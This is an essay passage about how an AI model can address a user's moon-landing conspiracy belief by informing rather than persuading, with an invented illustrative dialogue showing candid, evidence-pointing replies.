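An assistant may be about as convincing when it doesn't try to persuade. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell about as far when the AI was told only to inform. If the evidence doesn't change the user's mind, an assistant trying to persuade looks for another angle and may leave out whatever helps the other side. One that is only trying to inform can stop, and has no reason to hide the weak points in its case. Stopping is probably better with a user who is watching for signs of an agenda.

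One fair objection is that no answer only informs, because somebody has to choose which facts to include. The assistant can't avoid this, but it can ask itself whether it would choose the same way if the facts pointed in the other direction. A worse risk is that an assistant trying only to inform becomes vague. OpenAI forbids false neutrality where one side has no case, and Askell and Carlsmith count deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as dishonest. So the assistant should tell the Apollo user that the landings happened, but make a full attempt to change the user's mind only if invited, and do so openly. If a user is about to act on a dangerous belief, for example by stopping a child's medicine tonight, the assistant has good reason to press harder, still using only true reasons that it would be willing to explain.

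### An illustrative dialogue

The following conversation is invented, and nobody has tested it. It begins after the assistant has explained the rod in the flag.

"You have to say that," the user writes. "You're not allowed to say anything else."

The assistant answers, "I do have rules. The company that made me wrote them, and I'll turn down some requests, like help with making a bomb. I don't see anything about the moon landings in my instructions for this conversation. I can't inspect my own training, though, so my word isn't enough to settle this."

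The assistant has admitted the restrictions it knows about and said what kind they are. It can include the sentence about its instructions only if that sentence is true and the assistant is free to say it. Otherwise, it should give the reply without that sentence.

"I think the landings were real," it continues. "But the rod only explains the flag, and a film crew could have used one too. Who would have wanted to expose a fake in 1969?"

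The assistant states its view once, admits the limit of its argument, and then points to better evidence. The user can name anyone in answer to the question, so it isn't a trick.

"The Russians," the user writes. "They'd have been all over it. Unless somebody paid them off."

"That's possible. Before you look, you could decide how likely you think the payoff is, and what you'd expect their newspapers to have printed if it happened and if it didn't. Then you could find some from late July 1969 with the help of a large library, without relying on me. If they called it a fake at the time, that would count against what I've told you."

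The payoff is now part of the prediction, so the user can't add it later without weakening their case. The assistant has also said what would count against its own position. It doesn't summarise the newspapers, because the user would then have to trust the assistant again.

"Fine. But say 'apple' if they're making you say this."

"I could type it, but I might type it for anything you asked that way. You could test this by playing the same game with something you know is false."

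"I still think you're muzzled," the user writes.

"You may be right about some subjects," the assistant replies. "The newspapers will say the same thing either way."

It leaves the censorship claim there, because the user doesn't have to give it up before going to the library.
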